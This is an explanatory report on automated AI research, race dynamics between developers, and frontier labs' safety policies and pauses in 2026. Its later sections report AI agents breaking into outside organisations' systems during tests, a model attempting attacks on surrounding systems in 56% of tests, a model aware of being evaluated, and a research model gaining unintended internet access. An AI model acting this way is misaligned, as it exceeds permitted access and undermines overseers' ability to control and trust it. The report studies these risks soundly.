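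Cunningham and colleagues estimate $r$ at almost exactly 1, the borderline. They compare how fast software efficiency has grown with how fast developers have added research inputs. Efficiency has tripled each year, according to an older estimate, and both staff numbers and experimental computing power have also grown about threefold a year. The result depends heavily on which estimate of software progress is used. With the same growth in inputs, the highest estimate they list, a tenfold improvement each year, gives an $r$ of about 2.1. An estimate of 2.5-fold a year for pre-training at frontier scale gives about 0.8.

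The condition $r > 1$ applies once AI can do all the research. For today's partial automation, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research effort rises when models get slightly better. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of software efficiency has added about 4.5 points to that score. With $r$ at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that condition, Anthropic would have had to become roughly 15% more productive by switching from 4.7 to 4.8.

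To estimate the actual figure, they use a survey of Anthropic staff, who thought Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when the evidence for any gain was inconclusive. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

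Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger. They think the staff's fourfold figure is very probably too high, which would put the true return below 9%. But 9% is an average over a period in which agents improved enormously, so the latest points may well be worth more than the early ones. The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, and a 9% return would be enough. Their conclusion is more likely right than wrong, but a company with better internal data could reasonably reach a different one.

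A loop can also run for a while and then stop. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Once AI has improved the parts of the work it is good at, progress depends on the other parts. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", and they think AI may improve quickly at work that a computer can check, such as optimising code, without becoming much better at less tidy work.

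### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

Research needs experiments, which need chips, and adding AI researchers does not add chips. Whether a shortage of chips stops the loop depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. With enough good researchers, a developer short of chips might run fewer, smaller and better-designed tests. But if ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, the developer has to test them at close to full size, and extra researchers will have to wait for chips.

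Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used AI companies' purchases to try to determine whether chips can replace researchers. Over the past decade, pay has risen while computing power has become much cheaper, so if chips can replace researchers, companies should have shifted strongly towards chips. The paper estimates the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and an intelligence explosion is possible with a fixed supply of chips, but if it is below 1, they are complements and the feedback loop almost certainly slows down.

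Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, suggesting that chips and researchers can easily substitute for each other. They then allowed for the possibility that experiments may have to grow as frontier models grow, and counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. The estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra research labour is useless without extra experiments. Data from the same companies and years support opposite answers, depending on an assumption about experiment size that the data can't test.

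The data are also limited. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was one third of training computing for every company in every year. An error in that fraction would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but if the ratio changed over time, both results could be inaccurate. The near-zero result is especially vulnerable, because a constant ratio assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this and urge caution.

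The evidence that research uses a lot of chips is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other work that did not feed directly into a released model. The agents also need chips to run on, which leaves less chip time for testing their ideas. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

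A shortage of computing power is therefore a serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but a much weaker reason for a developer to leave its research to people. If waiting for experiments takes 40% of research time and nothing can shorten it, automating the rest could still make research up to 2.5 times as fast, according to the bottleneck formula. Agents that catch a bug before a large run or find a faster kernel are more valuable when chips are scarce, because wasted computing time is harder to replace. Better models also bring in money to buy more chips.

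### More code, fewer finished products

Studies of ordinary software companies show how much a gain in coding leads to more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone. Developers who had adopted all of them made 180% more commits, the small sets of changes that programmers save as they work, but worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases.

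The gap was wider for agents that work alongside a programmer, which increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This makes the two strong complements, so even unlimited AI-written code would bring only a limited gain. In the four app marketplaces they also examined, the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps had not.

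These results come from public code, and developers chose whether to adopt a tool, which could bias the comparison, though the matching corrects for some of this. The results also may not apply directly to AI research. An experiment's code often has to work only once, for one researcher, and doesn't need the packaging and support that a product does. A developer of AI models may therefore keep more of its coding gain than a maker of phone apps. It still has to turn many experiments into one working model, and Lambert expects most of the difficulty at that last stage.

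The closest case to a company deciding to speed itself up is a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the firm's records on 802 developers. It measures output in pull requests, which are bundles of code that a programmer submits for others to check and merge. The firm put no limit on AI use and reached its target, but only in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing with practice. Under the strictest statistical controls, the gain was about 1.5-fold.

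The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The bottleneck formula would predict this, and it happened at a company that was trying to save engineers' time and had no rival racing it to superhuman AI. The rates at which the firm reverted or later fixed changes stayed flat, so the thinner review did no obvious damage. But those rates don't capture flaws that nobody noticed, and such flaws matter more in a system that trains frontier models than in customer-support software.

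In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The tools date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents. When METR tried to repeat the trial, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which left an unrepresentative set of people and tasks. In a METR survey from May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The 2025 trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a good reason to discount such estimates, including the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

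Anthropic is more cautious in its formal assessments than its staff are. It sets its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration caused by AI at roughly a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In July 2026 it found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold and was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". Anthropic also monitors its own work for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the results as evidence that Anthropic shared but did not publish.

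The lack of a doubling is not surprising. Claude led 22% of Anthropic's AI research and development that month, by the company's own index. If that work would otherwise have taken 22% of the research time, and Claude did it instantly, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of 1.28. Claude's help with the remaining tasks would add to this, but to double its pace, a company has to remove at least half of the time its research takes. If the share that Claude leads keeps rising as it did between April and August, the speed-up will grow faster than the share, according to the same formula.

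### What the gain is worth

Companies often automate factories to save on wages, but that is a weaker reason for frontier developers to automate research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Sacking every researcher would therefore save at most that third, and the developer would lose whatever researchers still do better than AI. At the prices customers pay, the work of OpenAI's agents would already cost more than its researchers' salaries. OpenAI pays for both, so its aim is clearly to get more research done.

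Even a small speed-up is valuable. Suppose AI makes a developer's software progress 20% faster. After a year, the developer has made 14.4 months' worth of progress and is 2.4 months ahead of an otherwise equal rival that didn't use AI this way. If software efficiency triples every year, that lead makes the developer's software $3^{0.2}$, or about 1.25, times as efficient as its rival's. The developer can do with $10 billion of chips what its rival needs about $12.5 billion of chips to do.

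Being early also brings in money. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect. If better models drive that growth, a developer 2.4 months ahead of its old schedule would earn about 25% more at any given date. Revenue also depends on prices, salespeople and having enough chips to serve customers, so the real figure could be much lower. But these companies fund most of their spending with investors' money, and investors pay for expected growth, so a developer also benefits from looking like the fastest.

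Revenue and investment then pay for more chips, data and staff, which make the next model better. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop and think individual AI companies are clearly in one already. It is slower than a software loop because data centres take time to build, but it doesn't require $r$ to be above 1. It also eases the shortage of computing power that might stop a purely software-driven explosion.

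Some founders have made automated research their whole business. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, founded Recursive Superintelligence to build AI that does AI research. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who worked on AI chip design at Google, founded Ricursive Intelligence to have AI design the chips that AI runs on. Such firms start without a frontier developer's chips or customers, so they can catch up only if automation makes up for much of the difference. Their funding shows that the potential gains look large to investors, but it is not evidence that AI systems will be able to build their own successors.

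Automating research can be worth paying for even if a developer doesn't expect an intelligence explosion. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave only a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were more chips, would triple its pace by 2029. The median superforecaster (a forecaster with an exceptional record) gave 8%. Those forecasts predate most of the progress described here and may be too low. But even if they are right, a developer would want the 20% speed-up.

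When AI does a fifth of the work, a careful human review takes little time and can prevent a ruined training run, so even a purely selfish company should keep it. As AI's share approaches 95%, the review becomes the main limit on the company's speed, whether $r$ is 0.8 or 1.2. But an $r$ above 1 would make a lead more valuable. At 0.8, a developer that is two months ahead can expect a rival with similar resources to stay close enough to catch up. At 1.2, with research fully automated, the same lead could grow until the rival can't catch up, and a developer that believed this would have reason to accept far more risk to fully automate its research first.

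## Modelling a race in which caution costs speed

How much a developer loses by checking its agents' work carefully depends on whether its rivals do the same. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when rivalry pushes a developer to delegate more to its agents than it would without rivals.

### Two developers, one choice

In this model, two equally matched developers, A and B, can each either hold back, keeping people involved to check each step, or delegate the work to AI systems. The payoffs are in arbitrary units, with A's first.

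| | B holds back | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, −2 | 1, 1 |

A developer that delegates alone takes the lead and wins some of its rival's customers. If both delegate, neither gets ahead, and both lose checks that used to catch expensive mistakes. Yet whatever B does, A does better by delegating, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 1 instead of −2 if B delegates. The same is true of B, so both delegate and get 1 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A single owner of both companies would have both hold back, because that yields 6 in total and every other combination yields 2.

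The table leaves out the danger to everyone else in the race. Suppose each developer that delegates also imposes an expected loss $L$ on both, perhaps because its AI might escape control. A developer that delegates alone now gets $4-L$, and its rival gets $-2-L$. If both delegate, each gets $1-2L$.

If B holds back, A gains by delegating only when $4-L$ is more than 3, so $L$ must be below 1. If B delegates, A gains by delegating too when $1-2L$ is more than $-2-L$, so $L$ must be below 3. Whatever the other does, each developer therefore delegates when $L$ is below 1 and holds back when $L$ is above 3. When $L$ is between 1 and 3, each prefers to do what the other does, so it holds back if it trusts the other to hold back.

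How much A needs to trust B depends on $L$. If A thinks B will hold back with probability $p$, holding back is A's better choice when $p$ is above $(3-L)/2$. At $L = 2$, A needs to think it more likely than not that B will hold back. At $L = 1.2$, A has to be more than 90% sure.

The two developers may also disagree about the danger. If B thinks $L$ is 0.5, it will delegate whatever A does. If A thinks $L$ is 2, it would much prefer that both hold back, but once it expects B to delegate, it does better by delegating too. In this range, the less worried developer's choice determines what both do.

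*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race between states as a prisoner's dilemma that keeps the world at high risk. In its formula, a state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. The formula omits any loss from a disaster that hits both states, which amounts to assuming that $L$ is small. If states feared such a disaster enough, the same rivalry could leave them in the middle range, where trust matters.

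### How a close rival makes the leader less careful

Real developers can choose how careful to be, and one is usually ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, published in *AI & Society* 2016) presents a simple model of this situation. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins the race, so a team gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$, and otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves everyone with a payoff of 0.

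A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and $1-e$ if another team does, where $e$ is its "enmity" towards that other team. At $e = 0$ it doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under $s-\Delta$. It would then succeed with roughly that probability, so overtaking is worth about $s-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it can expect $s(1-e)$. Overtaking is the better choice when

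$$s-\Delta > s(1-e), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses $s = \Delta/e$, or 1 if $\Delta/e$ is larger than 1. With no competitor, it would choose 1.

With a lead of $\Delta = 0.3$ and $e = 1$, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams mind losing half as much ($e = 0.5$), the same lead allows a safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. A leader that tried for 0.8 would lose, because its rival could expect 0.5 from overtaking and only 0.4 from giving way.

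How much a competitor minds losing depends on what it thinks the winner will get. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that the prospect of global dominance for the winning country could set off intense competition between the United States and China. In the model, believing that the winner will dominate raises $e$ even if the belief is wrong. Companies that expect to share a large market after losing a round have less reason to take risks.

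Armstrong and colleagues also modelled races with more teams and with less information. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when $e = 1$ and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2, which makes the range of capability twice as wide as the range of caution.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, even its own | 0% | 60% |
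| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams generally mean more danger. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Once teams can compare themselves, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. Knowing everyone's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own if enmity is low and skill matters little.

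"Safety" in this model means the winner's chance of avoiding a disaster. Human checking of AI's work is one interpretation of it, which is sound only where the checks catch problems. A reviewer who approves every change slows the work a little and adds no safety, so dropping that review would not be reckless.

On this reading, the model suggests that a technical lead of the same size will allow less caution as AI does more of the research. Under the bottleneck formula, the larger AI's share of the research, the more speed a rival gains by dropping human review.

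### How close the real competitors are

Leads among public AI models are short. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped its capabilities index for about a year after March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

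That count is of models, and in some of the changes a company appears to have overtaken its own model. In Epoch AI's table, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro leads the models released by March 2026, and the next model to beat it is OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, seven weeks later. A company's lead can therefore last longer than a model's. The index also excludes models that companies use internally but haven't released.

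The other gaps are wider. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In cyber capabilities they were six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

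To use a real lead in the formula for $\Delta/e$, we divide it by the time a developer would save by dropping every check, since that time equals one full unit of safety. Nobody has measured that time. If it were five months, a seven-week lead would make $\Delta$ about 0.3, as in the example above, and with $e = 1$ the leader would give up most of its caution. A seven-month lead would make $\Delta$ more than 1, so the leader could keep every check and still win.

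On these figures, the pressure on an American developer to drop checks comes mainly from other American developers. Anyone who cites China to justify the hurry needs a reason to think that a seven-month lead is too short. It could be too short if automated research made progress much faster, or if checks came to delay a developer by a year instead of five months. A theft of model weights could also end the lead overnight.

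### The prize and the shared danger

In these models, developers rush because speeding up improves their chance of winning the prize and because other people bear part of the added danger. Gan (2026) tried to separate these two incentives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper models three companies during a "takeoff" from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable.

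At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a common rule set the companies' research share to maximise their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. Gan attributes 65% of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize and the rest to the shared danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%, the contest accounts for 44% of the difference.

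Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose to race at that pace. The model therefore can't show whether real companies will race, but it is more useful for comparing remedies if they do. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the baseline, lowers the 75% only to about 54%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost.

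### When improvements spread between rivals

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a paper from September, takes the competitive conditions as given and asks how quickly AI's improvements to AI research would build on one another. His measure is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is how much a better AI could raise research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and integration and reaches the next system, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Much as with Cunningham and colleagues' $r$, improvements build on one another if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and fade if it is below. In the basic model, more money or staff speeds up research but doesn't change $\mathcal{R}$.

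Delegation could change it, because human review is one of the bottlenecks that can lower $\chi$. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, $a$ is 3 and, at today's capability, $\sigma$ is 2 and $\chi$ is 0.5, so $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.75. A developer that raised $\chi$ above two-thirds by dropping reviews would push $\mathcal{R}$ past 1. But if the reviews had been stopping bad work, dropping them would let errors through and might lower $\chi$. Burtsev also points out that $\chi$ can be high with people heavily involved, if they evaluate and use AI's contributions efficiently.

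Improvements also spread between developers through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose that each improvement at either of two companies leads to an average of 0.8 further improvements at the same company and 0.3 at its rival. Neither company has a self-sustaining loop alone, but across the two companies each improvement leads to 1.1 more. Measuring each company separately would miss the self-sustaining loop they form together.

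Burtsev compares three ways of organising the competition with a reference case. His scale for AI runs from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of the current research paradigm, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He measures effort relative to the reference case and defines delay as the time before an improvement speeds up later research.

| Scenario | Effort | Delay (years) | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
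|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 1.0 | 0.5 | 12.90 | 11.83 |
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.40 | 6.13 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 8.97 | 4.45 |

Developers reach AGI first under global competition, but only about nine months earlier than under open exchange, despite putting in 50% more effort. They then reach superintelligence soonest under open exchange, because each developer can build on the others' improvements.

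These results depend on Burtsev's assumptions and are not forecasts. To fit expert surveys, he chose a rate of progress that would bring AGI in 2050 without any feedback, and he acknowledges that several of the other numbers have not been measured directly. He also assumes that global competition raises effort by 20%. The developers in his model don't make choices, so it can show what might follow if rivalry made them delegate, but not that rivalry would do so.

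Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about openness. If every company published its findings at once, he argues, none could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Burtsev assumes a fixed 20% fall in effort, whereas Gan lets the companies decide how much to slow down. Publication would plausibly both weaken the reason to hurry and give everyone better tools. In practice, as Gan concedes, companies publish late and selectively. An open model that arrives four months behind its closed rivals still leaves them four months to profit from being first, while speeding up everyone else's research.

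### When the same rivals meet again

Developers don't make this choice just once. They release model after model, and one that sees its rival drop checks can respond in the next round. Return to the first table, with $L = 0$, and suppose that each developer holds back until the other delegates and then delegates for good. Let $\delta$ be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Holding back brings 3 a round. Delegating brings 4 once and then 1 a round. Holding back is at least as good if

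$$3 \ge 4(1-\delta) + \delta,$$

which is true when $\delta$ is at least one-third. So even where a single round would make both delegate, the prospect of later rounds can make both hold back.

This works less well if a developer can hide what it is doing. If its rival needs four rounds to notice, the developer gets a payoff of 4 in each of them, and $\delta$ has to be at least 0.76. A developer that uses a new model internally for months before releasing it has this kind of head start.

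*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes more likely the further the leading AI gets ahead of a slowly rising level of safety. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and matching the pace of safety is not. When it is high, the reverse is true, and in between both are equilibria. These three cases match those in the two-player table, but the model is far more realistic. Patience and faster safety research make the slower pace easier to sustain, and a longer delay before rivals can see a firm's new capabilities makes it harder.

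Fudenberg and Koh therefore want more transparency, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model compete only once. A team that sees a close rival knows how much safety to give up, and it has no later round in which to punish anyone. AI companies today compete repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide for now.

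This would no longer hold if one round could decide the race. When $r$ is above 1 and AI does all the research, a small lead may grow until nobody can catch up, and the threat to respond in the next round would then deter little. Mutual restraint would therefore be weakest when full delegation became possible.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who run rival developers, soon voiced support. Executives in the middle range, who each want to hold back if the others do, would say this. But an executive who meant to race would also want the others to slow down and could make the same call, so whether the companies pause is better evidence of their intentions than what their executives say.

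### When the careless firm suffers most

In the models above, a disaster hits everyone, but many accidents mainly hurt the company that causes them. An unchecked agent might ruin a training run or leak the company's code. Suppose that each delegator has a chance $q$ of a setback that hands the lead to its rival, and leave out $L$. A developer that delegates alone gets 4 if all goes well and −2 if it doesn't, which averages $4-6q$. When $q$ is above one-sixth, this is less than the 3 it gets from holding back. If the rival is already delegating, holding back brings $-2+6q$ on average and delegating still brings 1, so holding back is better when $q$ is above one-half.

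A fairly modest risk of private failure can thus remove the temptation to delegate first, but only if the developer believes in the risk and the setback comes before the race is over. A flaw that shows up only after the company has won does not help its careful rival.

People may also respond less to private risk than this arithmetic suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game of at least five rounds. A safe move advanced a player one step, and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. They did not add to the opponent's risk.

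Participants often chose the unsafe move, and did so about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. They were much more likely to choose it after their opponent had. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was statistically weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analysis after the data did not support their preregistered hypotheses, so another team should test them.

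The payoffs gave players a strong reason to be unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up with AI models as players, reports that two unsafe players earned 2 each per round, while two safe players earned only 1 each. In the two-player table at the start, by contrast, mutual delegation is the worse result for both. The experiment is fair evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but it provides little evidence about whether executives with billions of dollars at stake would ignore a 90% chance of failure.

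Liability can make a player bear the harm it causes others. Suppose a court makes each delegator in the two-player table with $L$ compensate its rival for the loss it causes. The delegator now bears $2L$, so the thresholds of 1 and 3 fall to 0.5 and 1.5, and it has reason to hold back when the danger is half as great. Making it pay for harm to the public as well would lower the thresholds further.

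Developers currently bear only part of the harm they might cause. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts rated AI users and the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to most AI risks, and developers as somewhat less vulnerable. Yet they held developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments and regulators, most responsible for preventing harm. Saeri and colleagues describe this as a collective-action problem, in which a developer that slows down bears the whole burden while society gets most of the benefit.

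The experts rated competition itself among the most severe dangers, with a mean of 3.49 on a five-point scale, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before, and about 7% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so the 16.6% is not an estimate of the chance that people lose control of AI. The experts evidently think that policy can make competition much less dangerous, but we can't tell from their answers which policies would do so, because the survey didn't define the precautions.

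Liability would be least effective against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A developer worth $1 trillion has the same financial reason to avoid a $1 trillion disaster as a disaster that would cost a hundred times more. For harm on that scale, the penalty for carelessness has to come before the accident, for example through compulsory insurance with premiums based on how carefully the developer checks its agents' work.

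## Checking what companies did when they had reason to slow down

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Both companies had good reason to slow down, but both stood to lose ground to rivals if they did. Their responses are more direct evidence about competition than any theoretical model of a race. However, a "pause" in a headline can mean that a company stopped training a model, stopped using it or stopped selling it, and only some of these interrupt AI's work on its successors.

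### What the companies had promised

Frontier developers publish policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these policies and lists among their common features a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the developer has suitable safeguards in place.

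OpenAI's policy sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists. Another would be a whole generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. By the bottleneck formula, a fivefold speed-up requires AI to remove at least 80% of research time.

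OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. If the Critical capability is in self-improvement, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough.

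Anthropic's threshold is roughly a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for a model that substantially accelerates AI progress and another for a model that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind promises to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, before it widely uses a model that reaches either threshold, even inside the company.

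These thresholds differ so much that two equally capable models could fall on opposite sides of their makers' thresholds. A good engineering assistant for every researcher would meet OpenAI's High level without necessarily doubling anyone's pace. The companies also enforce the rules themselves. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

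OpenAI's 2025 update also makes the company's caution depend partly on what its rivals do. OpenAI can relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first have to say so publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped the promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

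The change did not stop or start any training, but it made future caution depend on being ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a leader can run every check without being overtaken only if its lead is large enough, and the new policy follows the same logic. The median model to top Epoch AI's index stayed there for only about seven weeks, so a developer could often truthfully say that it had no significant lead.

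One reasonable defence of the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. In Gan's model, most of the safety benefit disappears when only one company slows down. A promise that a company expects to break under pressure also isn't worth much. But employees, rivals and the public could hold Anthropic to the old pledge without first settling how far ahead the company was, which they can't do with the new policy.

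The rewrite is strong evidence that competition motivates companies to be less cautious, because the new condition is about competitors. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do in an emergency, and the company faced something close to one a few months later.

### The summer pauses

In July, during a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company used the time to strengthen the isolated systems in which it trains models and to extend its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI's own summary, that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

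Accounts differ on how much OpenAI stopped. Reuters wrote that the company had paused "much of its model development", in a report published by The Straits Times as *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers only to "certain frontier training", and the company continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Some training stopped for longer than two weeks, though. OpenAI didn't restart its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August, and in September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

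OpenAI's own policy gave it another reason to slow down. On 7 August the company concluded that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. No OpenAI model had previously triggered the safeguards for that level. OpenAI paused all activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Nearly two weeks later, a significant number of jobs were still on hold until OpenAI upgraded the systems they ran on.

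OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, two days later. It restricted Astra's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach a Critical threshold, and its release began 27 days after the company first said the model might have reached it. The threshold changed what OpenAI did, but the company itself decided when it had done enough.

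Part of OpenAI's evidence was a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, which gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests when OpenAI removed its safeguards. GPT-6 Astra never did. This result may not show how Astra behaves in ordinary work, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews developers' safety reports in his newsletter thezvi, describes Astra as highly aware of when it is being evaluated.

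At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. On 31 August, it reported in a post that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Only six months earlier, the company had dropped its general pledge to pause, so a company can evidently show restraint without such a pledge, at least when its own systems have just failed in public.

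The two companies were also slowing down at about the same time. A developer that pauses for two weeks loses much less ground if its closest rival is repairing its own systems too. The summer is therefore a fairly easy test of whether a company will stop while its competitors keep going.

### A second pause and a cancelled model

OpenAI faced a harder test in September, when one of its research models gained limited access to the internet, though the company had meant to keep it offline. OpenAI again stopped the reinforcement learning of its frontier models, and this time it also stopped running finished frontier models inside the company.

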